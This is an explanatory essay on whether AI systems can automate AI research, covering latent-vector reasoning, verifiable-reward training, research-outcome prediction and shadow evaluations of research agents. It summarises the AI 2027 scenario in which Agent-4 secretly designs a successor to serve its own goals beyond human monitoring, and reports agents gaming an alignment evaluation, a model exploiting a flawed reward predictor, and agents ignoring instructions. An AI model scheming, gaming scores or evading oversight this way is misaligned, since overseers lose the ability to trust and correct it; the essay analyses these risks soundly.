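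Developers can reward clarity, for example by penalising long programs, or choose a readable design, as Google did with its rule for assigning jobs to machines. Good explanations are harder to reward. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not anyone can follow it, so training on such checks doesn't improve the writing. If developers instead rewarded explanations that readers liked, a model might learn to write persuasive but wrong ones.

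Models may also stop reasoning in words. Today a model can write out its reasoning as text before it answers. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego described a method called Coconut. It takes the vector the network computes just before choosing a token and feeds it directly back in as the next input, so the model writes no words during those steps.

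Reasoning in vectors is attractive because a vector can carry much more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many, though a network would not use all of this capacity. Hao and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a small older model. Replacing written reasoning with vectors raised accuracy from 77.5 to 97.0 percent on a logic task that required planning, but lowered it from 42.9 to 34.1 percent on school mathematics problems.

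If AI research agents reasoned in vectors, people would lose the record of how an idea arose. The notes for Context-First DeltaNet show which agent suggested each part and why. Without such notes, someone would have to reconstruct those reasons by experimenting on the network. People could still study the finished design, because it would be a program.

Because the program is text, anyone with enough computing power can remove a line and test what happens, as researchers did with Lion. Those researchers also suspected that simpler programs transfer better to larger networks. If they are right, developers who want programs for larger networks will tend to choose simpler ones, even if they do not care about understanding them.

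AI can also help explain such work. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra to state clearly what the new code in the Unique Games proof achieves, and the model answered by combining claims from throughout the paper. Even small models can help trace what a program does. In the student experiment, Le and colleagues found that a reasoning model with 7 billion weights correctly predicted the output of the ordinary versions of the short functions 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the students.

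Readers still need a way to tell whether such an explanation is right. Mathematicians can check a simplified proof themselves or with Lean. To check an explanation of a training method, readers would have to derive a prediction from it, such as the network size at which the method stops helping, and train networks to test that prediction.

### What *AI 2027* forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses coding agents to speed up its own research. In early 2027 the agents help discover several new methods. One lets a model reason and store memories in vectors, which the scenario calls *neuralese*. OpenBrain uses this method to build a much stronger system, Agent-3.

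By the middle of the year, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute much. They wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, and they leave most of the work unread because they cannot keep up with it. The next system, Agent-4, thinks in vectors that Agent-3 understands as poorly as people understand Agent-3's. OpenBrain still has to rely on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, because its staff cannot do so themselves.

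In one of the story's two endings, Agent-4 works out the algorithms that training produced inside its own network and rebuilds them in a cleaner form as Agent-5. An AI as capable as Agent-4 can understand the new design, but people can't. Agent-4's goals differ from the company's, and it designs Agent-5 to serve its own. The people in charge see excellent test results but have no independent way to learn what else has changed.

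The scenario is a forecast, and its most alarming steps depend on assumptions about the goals of future systems, but the underlying safety problem is more general. Suppose an AI system proposes a training method that improves every benchmark but also makes the trained model more likely to hide its mistakes. Engineers who understood the method might foresee this and test for it. If they knew only that the scores had gone up, they would have to think of the right test by luck or ask an AI system that might have the same fault.

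In the other ending, OpenBrain becomes suspicious of Agent-4 and shuts it down. The company then abandons models that reason in vectors and trains less capable ones that think in English, so its staff can read their reasoning again.

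## What training data would a model need to invent better AI?

Coding models learned to program from the vast amount of code that people have published, but there is no comparable public record of how people invent AI methods. Researchers publish the finished method in a paper and a code repository, while their failed ideas and their reasons for trying one experiment before another mostly stay inside the laboratory.

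In the 2021 discussion under *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, the reader who thought data mattered more than faster engineers suggested that a company would gain more by adding its own codebase to the training data, but was pessimistic about adding code generated by Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex. Trazzi agreed about the generated code but noted that Copilot also recorded which suggestions programmers accepted, and believed it was already learning from these choices. A model's unchecked programs add little to its own training set, even in large numbers, but a record of which ones people kept or which ones passed a test adds new information.

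### What people have already written

Public code teaches a model the languages and libraries of machine learning, along with thousands of ways to build and train a network. But a repository usually contains only the finished program and rarely shows what the programmer tried first or how much worse the alternatives were.

A *commit* is a saved change to a program, usually with a short message about its purpose. Commit histories show how programs develop, which is closer to research than finished code is. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 4 terabytes of commits in a dataset called CommitPack, but only about 2 gigabytes remained after they selected commits with messages that read like clear instructions. Developers tend to commit the changes they want to keep, and few record what a change did to a network's performance. One exception is a public contest to train a small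 language model as fast as possible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found 1,516 training logs from this contest in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*.

Papers give reasons for a method and compare it with others, but they mostly leave out failures. Suppose 100 groups try a change that makes no difference, five of them measure an improvement by luck, and only those five publish. A model trained on these papers would have data on the five apparent successes but none on the 95 failures.

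AI laboratories have much of the missing data, including private code, logs of abandoned runs, and messages in which researchers argue about what to try next. These records can be hard to learn from. A researcher may change three things in one run, or drop a good idea because of a bug, without noting either. Agents can leave much better records, because their harness can save every idea, program and result.

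### How training on verifiable rewards works

A laboratory can also turn parts of AI research into tasks that a program can score, such as making a kernel faster or lowering a small network's prediction error. The model can then train on verifiable rewards, a method that *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two papers from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. A common version works like this:

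1. The model receives a task and makes several attempts, for example eight.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.
4. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
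5. The model moves on to other tasks, and the process repeats.

Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. But when all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every attempt gets 0, and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99 percent of its groups of eight will contain no success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new ways of reasoning for these problems. Its remedy is a curriculum that gives the model some outside help in working up to them.

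### Does this training teach new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. On several sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better when given a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This suggests that the training made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve but did not teach them to solve new ones.

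An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve and lose ground at the same time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2 percent | 0 |
| Average success with 1 attempt at each | 6 percent | 45 percent |
| Average success with 256 attempts at each | 99.7 percent | 50 percent |

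Later papers disputed the conclusion. In mathematics, the checker often looks only at the final answer, so with hundreds of attempts a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was right too, and found that training helped at every number of attempts. This objection is weaker for code, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass a large set of tests by luck.

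*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the original model could not solve, and some of them became solvable within 256 attempts. Training on the hardest group of problems raised the score at 256 attempts above the original model's, while training on easier groups could lower it. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found that learning from hard problems extends what a model can solve, though the model loses the ability to solve some easy ones.

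Researchers who look inside the networks disagree too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 reasoning-related internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which studied arithmetic errors, found that training changed the model's final choice of output but not how the network represents those errors.

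It now seems that training with verifiable rewards can do more than make a model's existing abilities more reliable, but how far it extends them varies with the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites long training runs that kept extending what a model could do on some difficult coding tasks and stalled on others. It also notes that this training can't produce an output that had zero probability beforehand. A language model gives every program some probability, however, so the practical question is whether training can raise it from negligible to useful.

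Losing rare solutions is a particular problem for a model that has to invent things, because program search can use an idea that turns up only once in 1,000 proposals. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can erase such solutions even as the model's first answers improve. Training a coding model to be right the first time may therefore make it a worse source of ideas for program search.

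### Data that models generate themselves

People who doubted Copilot's code anticipated a problem that researchers now call *model collapse*. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models got steadily worse when each generation trained on text written by the one before. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, a later model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

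Rare material tends to disappear first. If 1 percent of a model's programs use an unusual technique, a sample of 100 programs has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. A model trained on that sample would have none to learn from and would probably never use the technique. Real training sets are far larger, but some techniques in them are also far rarer than 1 percent.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoid this collapse if developers keep the original human data and add the generated data to it. Automatic checks also help by removing programs that don't work, but they don't bring back techniques the model has stopped using.

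In *self-play*, the model also makes up the tasks. In Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a single model sets itself small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It may have to work out what a program will output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a few examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for setting harder puzzles. On average, the best version with 7 billion weights did slightly better on coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. However, it had already learned from a great deal of human code and text before self-play began.

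An interpreter can confirm what a program outputs in a fraction of a second. A new training method has no such quick check.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

The results of past experiments can also serve as training data. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked models which had scored better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time without the extra training, and 77 percent of the time with the training and a tool that looked up older papers.

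The researchers also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 specialists in language processing, with five specialists judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the model was right on 29 (64.4 percent). Counting only the specialist who did best on each topic raises the human score to 27. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each judgement, so the result compares the model with their quick intuition, not with what an expert could work out in a week. In another test, on unpublished ideas that no model could have read about, the system was right in 21 of 33 cases. That sample is small, but people had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

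Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on most of a set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. They tested each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25 percent. The small model scored 77.1 percent and GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent. On newer ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis, both scored about 46 percent. The small model had apparently learned much more about language processing than about research in general.

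Both groups had trouble getting useful reasons along with the predictions. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, its accuracy was only 48 percent. Mule and colleagues rewarded their model for reasoning its way to the right prediction, but one version stopped giving reasons. After they added a penalty for short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version preferred an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. If a model like this helped choose a new training method, the method might work well but come without an explanation, as Shazeer's gated layers did.

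Newer models predict experiment results fairly well without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effect of 269 ideas on scores in eight machine-learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right about the direction of the change 82 percent of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the size of the changes, and it usually underestimated the large ones.

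Records of past experiments may help a model predict how well new changes will work more than switching to a better model does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 records, which took 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to produce. In one experiment, 13 language models ranked untested changes to a small network, and each ranking was compared with the real one on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With records, even the worst model scored 0.64, slightly above the best model's score of 0.62 without them. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for as long as possible raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even with the least reasoning.

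Records from one kind of network also helped predict results on another, though not as well. They can mislead when the starting points differ. For example, based on similar changes to other networks, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a network that already used Muon, but the variant made it worse. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of failed experiments, which papers seldom report.

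This kind of knowledge is separate from the ability to write the code. Zhao and colleagues showed models the settings, the code and the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs, and asked them to predict the rest. A model with 9 billion weights trained on public logs matched the best large model at predicting smooth error curves, but no method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Prediction is also only one part of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement by having models design a series of experiments.

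### Training a model to propose better experiments

A model that predicts results can save computing even if nobody uses it for training. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose which of 15 proposed programs a research agent should run next. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach a score that had previously taken it 24.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* and trained a model to make better proposals. They wanted to use verifiable rewards, but testing 25,600 proposals at about 45 chip-hours each would have cost more than $16 million. Instead, they used GPT-6 Sol to predict most of the results from 100 real experiment records, and ran about 100 more experiments during training to correct its predictions.

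Before training, 70 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's proposals for ordinary language models made the network worse. Training reduced this to 39 percent, and the model's average gain on tasks it had not trained on was 2.6 times that of GPT-6 Sol. Training Qwen only to imitate 300 past proposals made its suggestions worse on average.

The real experiments were essential. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol no new results, its accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72 to 37 percent, which is worse than chance. Qwen had learned to make the kinds of proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. One was an optimizer change that GPT-6 Sol predicted would help but that did harm in practice. This is another case of reward hacking, but it exploits a mistaken prediction instead of a faulty test.

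### Can models produce the ideas in future papers?

Choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with one. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tested whether models could arrive at the central ideas of 87 prominent deep-learning papers published between May and September 2026. Because the models would almost never do so unaided, it measured how much help they needed.

The test resembles Twenty Questions. The model asks a question about the target idea, lists possible answers and gives each one a probability. A second model, which has read a summary of the paper, picks the right answer. If the model gave that answer probability p, it adds −log₂ p bits to a running total, so a more surprising answer adds more. For example, if the model gives "computer vision" a 30 percent chance of being the right field and it is right, the total rises by 1.74 bits. The total grows until the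 model proposes an idea that a third model accepts as essentially the same as the one in the paper.

Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of hints, which implies that it would produce a typical target idea without help at least once in about 10²¹ attempts. The true chance could be much higher, since the second model may not have found the shortest hints. The estimate is also for one particular idea that another group published, while a researcher needs only some good idea.

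The bits each model needed give some indication of what it lacked. For Claude Opus 5, about 60 percent of the bits went on finding keywords, many of them for concepts outside its first guesses. Later training can make a large difference. On an easier version of the test, GLM-5.3 needed 53 bits and GLM-5.2 needed 101, though both started from the same initial training. Neither version tests whether a model can identify which ideas are worth pursuing, and a model could produce a brilliant idea among millions of bad ones without picking it out.

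### What a large set of experiments would cost

A company could create its own data by running experiments for the purpose. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what any laboratory spends. Training takes about 6 operations for each weight and token. A network with 150 million weights, trained on 15 billion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (1.5 × 10⁸) × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) = 1.35 × 10¹⁹ operations.

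If a chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this takes 33,750 seconds, or about 9 hours. At the same rate, a larger network would take about 540 hours.

| | Small trials | Larger trials |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 150 million | 1.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 billion | 100 billion |
| Chip-hours for one trial | About 9 | About 540 |
| Cost of 100,000 trials at $2 per chip-hour | About $1.9 million | About $108 million |
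| Time for 100,000 trials on 10,000 chips | About 4 days | About 7 months |

Real trials can take longer than this formula predicts. Each of the runs that Lin and colleagues used for their estimate should have taken about 16 hours but took 45. Repeating each trial three times, to separate small gains from luck, would also triple the total running time.

A large AI company could pay for either set. The small trials are cheap, but they could teach a model to prefer ideas whose benefits shrink as networks grow, as those of Context-First DeltaNet mostly did. The best dataset would probably contain many small trials and enough large ones to show which gains last in larger networks. Nobody knows whether 100,000 trials would be enough, or far more than a model needs.

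### Would code alone be enough?

AutoML-Zero didn't need human text or code to learn from, but it relied on very fast tests. When each test takes hours, a search needs good proposals, and a model needs training data to learn how to make them.

Code provides much of the training data a model needs for ordinary programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that Codex learned faster when it started from a general language model instead of random weights, but its final results were no better. Public code contains a lot of English in its comments and documentation, so even a model trained only on code would learn some language and general knowledge.

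Research seems to depend more on what a model has learned elsewhere. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained the older GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs of ideas, it reached only 54 percent, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4.1. They attributed the difference to GPT-4.1's better general reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI. Before that training, summaries of whole papers had helped GPT-4.1 much more than abstracts did, presumably because abstracts leave out most of the detail about what worked. The team of agents that produced Context-First DeltaNet also did worse without its scientific profiles, though only in a single run.

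These comparisons all differ in more than the amount of code. A fairer test would be to train two models of the same size, one on code alone and one on code, papers and experiment records, and give both the same computing time to look for better designs. I expect the second model would win easily.

If experiment records matter as much as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, the companies that run the most experiments will have the best training data for inventing AI. Each new model would add to those records as it worked, and competitors could not get them from public sources such as GitHub.

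## Can these models do the parts of research that no automatic test can score?

A model can learn from records of past experiments to guess which of two ideas will score higher, but someone must first decide what to score. In the searches described so far, people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. Critics of the self-improvement argument think that making these choices is the hard part of research, and that high scores on gradable tasks are weak evidence that a model could do it.

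*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses this question in terms of hill-climbing, which means changing something, measuring the result and keeping the change if the score improves. An agent can hill-climb to a faster kernel or a lower prediction error, but not when it has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again, because it has no score to follow.

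Suppose the question is how precisely people can control a chatbot's personality. Before anyone can measure success, someone has to decide which traits to test, what counts as control and which existing method to beat. An agent that picks three easy traits may score very well without finding anything interesting.

### The shadow evaluations

Most tests of AI research leave out this part of the work because they normally give the agent a metric to improve. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is a noisy test. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit dozens of papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

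Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. People who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as conference reviewers would.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a group at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The second is about networks that make predictions from tables of data, and the task was to design a detector for when new data no longer resemble the old. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days (five at first, then a one-day extension), $3,000 in model credit, rented GPUs and free use of the web. It could also send drafts to AI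 reviewers, one inside the harness and three outside it.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing, and their literature reviews impressed both graders. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. More than half also expected them to select flattering results, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the data did not support them.

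Their opening hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with. The agents did worse after their first experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on tabular data tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours. David Africa, the other grader, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

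From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the agents failed:

1. **Poor judgement of the standard.** The agents drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and did not recognise how far they were from a publishable result.
2. **Uncreative responses to problems.** When a reviewer criticised the design of an experiment, they usually added caveats or made a smaller claim instead of designing a better one.
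3. **Too little backtracking.** They reran individual experiments but never abandoned the whole approach, although they could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts.
4. **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
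5. **Instruction drift.** They acknowledged rules at the start and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

The agents' internal reviewer had warned them about many of the faults that the human graders found, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. For example, Africa complained that the personality traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's last self-review had already called them "the friendliest possible case". But the reviews listed serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One outside tool was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendations in their final reports.

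### How far the result carries

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the question in their own way, so a blind reviewer might have given the papers higher scores. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely. These biases could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but they don't explain the tenth page or the fifteen rounds of bad reviews from another copy of the same model.

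A weak harness is a more serious worry. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The set-up also required the agent to write a paper, even if it had nothing to report. In Huxiu's Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, an outside expert suggests that a harness with tighter controls would fix some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after their pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples, and the main problems remained.

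They then repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, using a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent had the opposite budget problem, because it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contributed nothing new. But the agent did find and use a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or between sources, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

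Newer models have since replaced both of these. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. According to Willison, Anthropic's original policy was to do this without telling users, but it changed the policy after complaints. Kirgis and colleagues promised follow-up runs on more papers with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described these runs as a plan.

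### Anthropic's comparison of research decisions

A six-day project contains hundreds of decisions, and Anthropic has tried to evaluate such decisions one at a time. Its staff picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which the company's researchers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. The staff gave several Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude with access to the session's outcome judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

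Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With only 129 moments, chance could move either figure by 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Mythos Preview's 64 percent comes only from moments where the researcher chose badly, so it does not show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this, and ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This is also some evidence that the judge, itself a Claude model, does not simply favour Claude's suggestions, since it would then have favoured them here too.

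If a researcher met the two kinds of moment equally often, the model would win 64 percent of the detours and about 20 percent of the others, or about 42 percent overall. It would win more than half overall only if detours made up more than two thirds of the moments. Most real decisions probably fall somewhere between the two kinds, and Anthropic gives no figure for those.

The judge also had to imagine where the models' proposed steps would have led, because nobody carried them out. With hindsight, it may have favoured whichever step looked most like the solution the researcher eventually found, even if another was more sensible given what was known at the time. Outsiders can't grade the sessions again because they are internal. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought the article as a whole contained "some marketing" along with a lot of sincere belief.

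The trend across models is stronger evidence than the win rates, because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. But choosing the next step in an investigation is a smaller task than deciding whether the investigation is worth doing. The shadow-evaluation agents made many reasonable local decisions and still spent days on an approach that wasn't making progress.

### rTaste

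*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested an earlier step, deciding what to try after reading a new paper. Six models each read seven papers on language processing, chosen from August and September 2026 so that there would be few follow-ups to copy. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments, set a threshold that each result would have to pass, estimated the probability of passing, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they would be to run. Each model did this once alone and once as a small team of copies.

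Another model then ran every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one A100 chip. Three models audited the results, and two more checked the literature. Together, they judged 194 of 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone) | The same, as a team | Beyond the paper and not obvious, out of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
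| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 3.71 | 42 of 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 3.29 | 42 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 10 of 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 7 of 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 2.00 | 13 of 70 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 12 of 70 |

The four larger models can clearly propose worthwhile small experiments, though often predictable ones. About 44 percent of all proposals matched lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone, and only 5 percent opened a new direction. One paper argued that its method was correct, and the larger models, alone and in teams, all wrote the same check of that argument as their first experiment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had the most unusual ideas, but the reviewing models recommended a larger study more often for the two larger Claude models' experiments.

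The models were less impressive at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. Their forecasts were better than always predicting the average success rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The agents had therefore apparently learned little about what would work from searching the literature and reading the code.

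Choosing which experiments to run matters less when they are quick to run. A laboratory that can run five in an afternoon can try them all, but it has to choose when each one means training a large network. None of the experiments discussed here came close to that scale.

rTaste has no human contestants, so it can't show whether a good doctoral student would propose three worthwhile experiments out of five or all five. It also compares models from the same few months, which makes it evidence about the difference between large and small models and not about improvement over time. And language models did all the judging. Two of the three auditors were also contestants, though they did not know whose experiment they were reading. Kanke cites earlier studies in which automated judges reproduced experts' preferences only partly, or little better than chance.

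### Does success on gradable tasks carry over?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want frequent open-ended tests to show whether self-improvement is getting closer. There is good evidence for a gap, at least in the models they tested. It is much less certain that the gap is growing, because scores on verifiable tasks go back years while the shadow evaluations cover a single summer.

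Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that training on verifiable rewards improves whatever an automatic check can mark right or wrong, so large gains in code and mathematics are expected and don't imply gains elsewhere. Salvaggio also thinks many copies of one model will converge on the same ideas unless something adds variety. The repeated first experiment in rTaste fits this, although models from different companies converged there too.

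The same objection applies to the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it had unusual access to Anthropic. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the assessment's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as showing no clear bottleneck ahead.

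One reply to the critics is that models have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Unique Games Conjecture. A proof checker can confirm a finished proof, but it can't identify a promising line of attack. A model that finds a long proof has to choose intermediate goals and abandon dead ends with little guidance, so it must have gained some judgement from training on checkable answers. I think this is the best argument against a strict division between the two kinds of task. But people had posed the mathematical question decades earlier and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer, whereas the agent with the tabular data had to work out for itself what a convincing answer would look like.

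Another reply is that people can turn much of AI research into tasks with a score. Anthropic did this with a safety problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak supervisor's own performance (0 percent) to that of the strong model when trained on correct answers (100 percent). Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 percent after a total of 800 hours' work, which cost about $18,000.

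The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect then vanished on Anthropic's production models. It also reports that the agents had repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and that Anthropic considers the problem unusually well suited to automation. So the agents were much better than people at raising the score, but the score did not measure whether the method would work on production models. Noticing that and designing a better score again takes research judgement.

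A reliable AI reviewer could automate some of this judgement, because its verdicts could serve as a reward in training. In the shadow evaluations, the internal AI reviewer rejected every draft, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that all the drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones would require both kinds.

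Anthropic also argues that research could go much faster even if the critics are mostly right about judgement. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could supply the direction while agents did nearly everything else. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is incremental improvement on a well-defined target.

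### What the evidence has settled

Both sides now agree that agents can do most of the engineering in a research project and that people still set the direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. A METR risk assessment that Kanke cites found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

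It is also fairly clear that an automatic score is not enough to make a research problem easy for an agent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to find a new training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. The critics' division between gradable and open-ended work doesn't explain this result, because the task was gradable and the agents still lacked a good enough idea.

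The newest models still cannot fully do this work, though the evidence is mixed. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning problems where they had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. But in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, including planning research projects, and graded the work as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent. In an earlier, smaller attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task.

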